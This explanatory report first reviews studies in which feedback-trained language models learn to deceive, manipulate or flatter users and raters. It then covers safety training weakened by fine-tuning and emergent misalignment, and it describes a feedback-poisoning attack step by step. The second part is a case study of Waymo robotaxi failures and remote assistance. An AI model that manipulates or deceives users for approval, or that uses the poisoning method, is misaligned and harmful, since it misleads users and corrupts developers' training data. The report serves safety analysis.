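Sycophancy is a mild example of a model learning to influence the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking assistance. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone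 else.

Common cases dominate when an update has to trade one group of users against another, but a model that can tell the groups apart can raise its reward from a small group without lowering it elsewhere. It then learns to do what that group approves of, which may be the opposite of what they need, and a test on typical users would not reveal the problem. Adding safety examples to the training sometimes helped and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows that such training can have this effect but doesn't measure how often this happens with real people.

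In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval and asked people to judge the answers under a time limit. The models became more convincing but not more accurate. After training, people approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions on long texts and 18 for programming tasks. A rater who has never seen an edge case is even less able to judge an answer about it.

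More recently, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people rated flattering advice about personal conflicts as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Collecting more ratings of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

### Poisoned feedback

Some users will give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel et al., 2025) showed how a single user could do this with only prompts and ratings. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a normal answer and a planted one, then gives a thumbs-up if it returns the planted answer and a thumbs-down if it returns the normal one. When the developer trains on these ratings, the planted content can appear in answers to people who never saw the prompt. Hilel and colleagues used the method to insert invented facts, insecure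 programming habits and fake financial news.

The attack is likely to be easiest in rare cases. An attacker with 50 accounts has almost no effect on a common question that receives 100,000 honest ratings, but outvotes the honest users on a question about an uncommon drug interaction that receives only 20.

Developers can limit the influence of any one account, or ignore ratings that disagree with the majority. But in a rare case, the person who disagrees may be the only one who knows the answer. A pharmacist who marks a popular answer as dangerous looks much like an attacker in the statistics. It is safer to send such disagreements to an expert than to rely on the ratings, though this again requires human review.

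### Updates that weaken safety training

An update can also make a model less safe even when all the feedback is honest. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 chat model on a widely used set of harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

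In the 2026 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan uses this result to warn about models that keep learning after release. Chan's other example is an experiment by Jack Morris, who trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a small collection of web text. This was enough to turn it back into something like a base model, which continues text without the assistant behaviour that later training adds.

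These models lost something they had learned, but a model can also learn a much broader lesson than its training examples contain. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Developers want corrections to generalise to new cases, but bad lessons can generalise too.

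### Would better continual learning preserve alignment?

An optimist could reply that much of this is ordinary forgetting, so a model that could learn new things without losing old ones would also keep its safety training. Chan offers a cautious version of this reply, saying that if continual learning is "solved" in the right ways, "we can avoid these issues", and then asks whether the audience agrees.

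Methods that reduce forgetting seem to help when harmless updates weaken a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues reduced the damage by mixing safety examples into the new data, a form of replay, although the model remained less safe than before. In later work, Qi and others found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, such as the start of a refusal. Keeping the probabilities of those words close to their original values during fine-tuning preserved more of the model's safety.

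The reply works less well for the other failures. A system that never forgot anything and learned exactly what its feedback taught would still learn to flatter users who reward flattery, and it would remember any false fact an attacker planted. To avoid this, the system would also have to judge which feedback to trust. If the "right ways" of solving continual learning include that judgement, the reply is almost true by definition, and it leaves open the hard problem of how to make that judgement.

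Chan suggests separating a model's core values from beliefs that experience may change, perhaps by adapting existing methods such as elastic weight consolidation. For example, a self-driving car should update its rules when traffic law changes but continue to obey the law. The aim is sensible, but elastic weight consolidation gives rare skills little protection. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, so the developer would have to include them deliberately. Strong protection would also make a mistake in the core values harder to correct.

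A model that keeps learning is also difficult to check, because current safety evaluations are too expensive to repeat continually, as Chan points out. Composer can have a new version every five hours, so an evaluation that took a week would cover about one version in 34. The model may also adapt to the evaluations.

Chan's list also includes metamorphic testing, which takes fewer resources. The developer changes something that should make no difference and checks whether the answer changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey a stop sign both by day and by night. A similar test for sycophancy would show a chatbot the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. The tester doesn't need to know how good the plan is, which makes the method useful for edge cases without an agreed answer. However, it measures only consistency, so a chatbot that gave every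 plan the same high praise would pass.

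## Robotaxis, school buses and a city blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis use both remedies on public roads. The company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, updates its whole fleet's software as failures come to light, and its cars can send a request for help to a person while driving. Because Waymo has to report safety defects to a federal regulator and one school district has cameras on all its buses, outsiders can follow several edge cases from the first failure to the repair and what happened afterwards.

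### How the cars get updates and help

Waymo's cars improve through shared software updates rather than by learning individually. Staff look for failures in data from the fleet, engineers change the software and test it, and Waymo installs the new version in stages until every car has it. New versions normally come out on a schedule, but the company can release an urgent repair, or hotfix, in between. A repair or a mistake can therefore reach thousands of cars within weeks.

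Human help comes through remote assistance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, defines this as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. When the car sends a question, an agent answers but doesn't steer. The car takes the answer into account as it drives itself.

### Buses in Atlanta and Austin

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. According to a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, the car came out of a side street, turned left across the front of the bus, close to where children were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened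 an investigation on 17 October. By December, Atlanta's schools had reported six such passes since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

Austin found many more because it had cameras on all 519 of its buses. A school police officer said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's drivers had not reported any passes by Waymo cars, but the videos showed them. By 20 November, the district had counted 19 passes since the school year began. In one, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

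Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the Atlanta incident an "edge case" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). That label is debatable because, although a stopped school bus may be unusual for one car on one day, the fleet had plenty of examples to learn from. Waymo later told a television station that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (quoted in Education Week, 2026).

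### A fault that an update introduced

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, it released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. The new software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

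This was a regression. The rule about priority vehicles was already in the software, but it had not caused this behaviour until a different part of the system changed. The car stopped for the bus, then treated not impeding other vehicles as more important than staying stopped. More training pictures of school buses would not necessarily have helped, because the car had to learn which of the two rules comes first.

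Philip Koopman had asked whether the passes were an old problem or a new one. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he argued that if the problem was new, Waymo's earlier safe miles were poor evidence of how its cars handle school buses, because the cars were running different software then. Waymo's explanation largely confirms that the problem was new.

But the August release probably doesn't explain every pass. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the release. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December. Some of the other passes may have had different causes, and repairing this fault would not have prevented those.

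### The repair and what followed

The first pass that Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such passes, and on 30 October a safety committee approved a hotfix that gave staying stopped higher priority. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The period from the first pass to the end of installation was 56 days, in which the fleet drove about 16 million miles at its usual rate of 2 million a week.

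Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Austin disagreed, and in a memo of 20 November its lawyers counted five violations since Waymo announced the update in writing on 5 November. These violations are weak evidence against the update, because installation took until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

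The district soon had better evidence, with its 20th citation coming by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Austin had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days, but Waymo had refused.

On 10 December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. The recall covered the update that Waymo had already installed, so no car had to go back to a workshop.

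The district also helped Waymo collect better data that month. It provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. This was a sensible way to collect examples that are awkward to stage on a public road. But the district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. The car park also lacked other traffic, which mattered in the next documented pass.

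### The wrong answer of 12 January

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped on a road with two through lanes in each direction, with its stop arms extended and its red lights flashing. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

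The car acted correctly until it received the answer. It stopped and asked instead of relying on its own uncertain judgement. If it had simply waited for the bus to leave, it would have obeyed the law.

The NTSB hasn't determined why the agent said no. Automation bias seems an unlikely explanation, because if the question's wording favored either answer, it was "yes". The agent may have had a poor view or assumed from the passing cars that the bus's signals were off.

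Whatever the reason, one agent's answer could decide whether a car passed a school bus. Waiting unnecessarily behind a bus takes a minute or so, while passing one wrongly could kill a child, so Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes. If each agent were wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only 0.04% of the time, but they would be looking at the same scene, so their mistakes would often coincide. The help desk would also have to answer more questions, and it had already run short of capacity in December.

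### Did the school-bus repair work?

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

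Both statements can be true because the fault was widespread for only about two months before the repair, while NHTSA's query covers a much longer period afterwards. Most incidents could therefore come after the repair even if cars were passing buses less often than before.

Austin's school district reported 19 passes in about the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. It reported five more by mid-January, or about one a week excluding the holidays. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so the November update may have done little in Austin.

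The later record is much better. If cars had continued to pass Austin's buses once a week, the cameras would probably have caught about 20 more passes between the end of March and early November, even excluding the summer holidays. If Waymo is right that there were none, something changed. The cause may have been further software updates, better answers from agents or routes that avoid school buses, but Waymo didn't specify which in its statement to Reuters. Its cars may also have passed buses without receiving citations, since the first pass that Waymo traced to the August fault didn't lead to one, and Atlanta relied on witnesses.

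The school-bus case is some evidence that a fleet can get better at handling situations it has met before. The improvement took at least four months longer than Waymo first said, and came after a software repair, a data-collection session and several further failures.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

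But cars sometimes requested an agent's confirmation that it was safe to go. With so many signals dark, these requests arrived faster than agents could answer them, and cars stood waiting in traffic. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

City officials told a hearing in March 2026, summarised by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

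Waiting for help was the wrong default here, though it would have been the right one behind Austin's school bus. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 in the engineering classification of automated vehicles, meaning the car can bring itself to a safe stop without a person. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in the less capable Level 3.

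### Why simultaneous questions overwhelm a small desk

A small help desk works well when cars need help at unrelated times. Suppose 1,500 cars share 20 agents, and each agent takes 30 seconds per question, so the desk can answer 40 questions a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks once an hour. The desk then receives an average of 25 questions a minute, and if the cars ask independently, it receives more than 40 in only about one minute out of 500. When a short queue forms, the spare capacity soon clears it.

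In a blackout, the cars all need help at the same time for the same reason. If each moving car now requests help every 10 minutes, the fleet initially sends 150 requests a minute. The queue grows until so many cars have stopped that the rest send only 40 requests a minute. At that point, 400 cars are moving and 1,100 are waiting, each for about 27 minutes.

The desk would need 75 agents, nearly four times its normal staff, to keep up from the start. At the hearing, Waymo would not say how many agents it has per car or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

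The real queue may have been worse than in this model, because cars also block each other. Even if an agent answers one car's question immediately, that car may stay stuck behind another that is still waiting. Smith pointed out that clearing a jam like this may require helping particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. He also suspected that companies generally have poor methods for sorting requests when there are too many.

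Sending one answer to every affected car would help more than adding staff. If a thousand cars request confirmation at a thousand dark signals, they mostly need the same information, that the power is out, and one person could confirm this for all of them. Waymo took a similar approach when it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It said it was also revising confirmation rules from its early deployment, and told the hearing that it had introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems.

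However, when the cars ask fewer questions, people check fewer of their decisions. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that treats every dark signal as a four-way stop could miss an officer's instructions. Nothing in the public record links Waymo's change to such an error, but the company should test how its cars respond when an officer is directing traffic at a dark signal.

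### Flooded roads

Waymo's next failures involved water. On 4 April 2026, crews pulled an empty Waymo car out of high water in San Antonio. On 20 April, floodwater carried another into a creek, where it stayed for four days, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the second car detected water that might be too deep to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and continued at a lower speed. A better detector alone would not have saved the car, because the error was in the decision to continue. Asking a person what to do might have saved it, if the car had stopped while it waited for an answer.

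Waymo restricted the conditions in which its cars could drive that same day, changing their maps and using weather information to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent repair when it filed the recall.

Avoiding a situation is quick and can be very safe. But a car kept away from floods learns nothing about water, and the restriction works only if the company predicts where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

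### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its driverless freeway service to the public in November 2025, when Mawakana said that "the edge cases are different" on freeways. Expansion exposed the fleet to more edge cases, as Koopman's heavy-tail argument predicts. Waymo listed 13 cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five did the same on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction on 18 May. The cars probably failed in groups because they all run the same software, so the next car is likely to repeat a mistake unless the company can warn it in time.

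According to Waymo, the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because the car again followed the wrong rule. Waymo stopped freeway driving after the May incidents and updated its software in June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

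The incidents resumed in the autumn. Waymo reported eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. The department said the incidents had recurred after Waymo's corrective measures. Waymo then stopped freeway service everywhere.

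California treated these cases as the same problem coming back, which would mean that the June repair had failed. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo attributed them to "unusual circumstances", which would make them closer to new cases. The distinction makes little difference to a construction worker standing behind the cones, and the public can't settle it without knowing what the June version had learned to recognise.

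### A police roadblock and an officer's signals

An incident on 6 November looks more like a new case. Highway patrol cars in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. A Waymo car tried to get past them until an officer swerved in front of it.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering his first traffic break after moving to California. He didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind because it was clear that drivers shouldn't pass a police car swerving with its lights on. A car would need general lessons like this to handle new situations. However, Waymo's software may have already encountered traffic breaks in training.

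This report's example of a police officer with a raised hand also has a real counterpart. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall concerning junctions where officers direct traffic. A car had followed an officer's directions and was in a collision after something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, which is very similar to the school bus failure a year earlier. A car that had learned to stay stopped, once told to stop, until someone lets it go might have handled both. Waymo's repair for school buses either didn't teach the cars this general rule or didn't teach it reliably enough. This is only one pair of failures, and they may have had quite different causes in the software, but it is what we would expect if each repair mainly covered the kind of case that prompted it.

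### The crash record and the missing denominator

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Two outside analyses mentioned in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) also found that its cars are safer. An analysis of federal data for the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that crashes per million miles were falling.

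This record provides almost no information about school buses. None of the passes that Waymo traced to the August fault caused a collision, so they don't appear in the crash figures.

To judge how well Waymo's cars handle school buses, outsiders would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally. The company's figure of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" is too vague, because it may include buses that were moving or parked. Most of the known violations also come from one city with cameras, while the encounters come from the whole country.

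Austin allows a fairer comparison, because the same cameras record everyone. They catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 3,500 in half a school year, so Waymo's 24 passes by mid-January were about 0.7% of the total. Waymo did better than other drivers only if its cars made up more than 0.7% of the traffic meeting stopped buses in Austin. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo did perhaps ten times worse, which would mean its share was about 0.07%. Waymo could settle the question by publishing the number of stopped buses its cars met.

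A reader who replied to Koopman's article asked whether a car that is much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations is a good trade. If there were no other options, it probably would be, because ordinary crashes injure far more people. But Waymo could have avoided the trade and kept most of the safety benefit. Austin had asked it to pause only during the hours when children were boarding and leaving buses, and Koopman suggested that it could also have used safety drivers or used tracking apps to avoid the buses.

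### What investigators have still to settle

The NTSB is still investigating the January pass and the similar ones in Austin. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months from early 2026. The report could establish why the agent answered "No", and whether the other passes after the repair also involved remote assistance or came from software faults.

In its query, NHTSA has to determine whether the November 2025 update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It is also examining a separate January 2026 accident in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. As of late November 2026, Waymo had no permanent fix for its cars' problems with closed freeway lanes, and California will keep its ban until the company shows that its fixes work.
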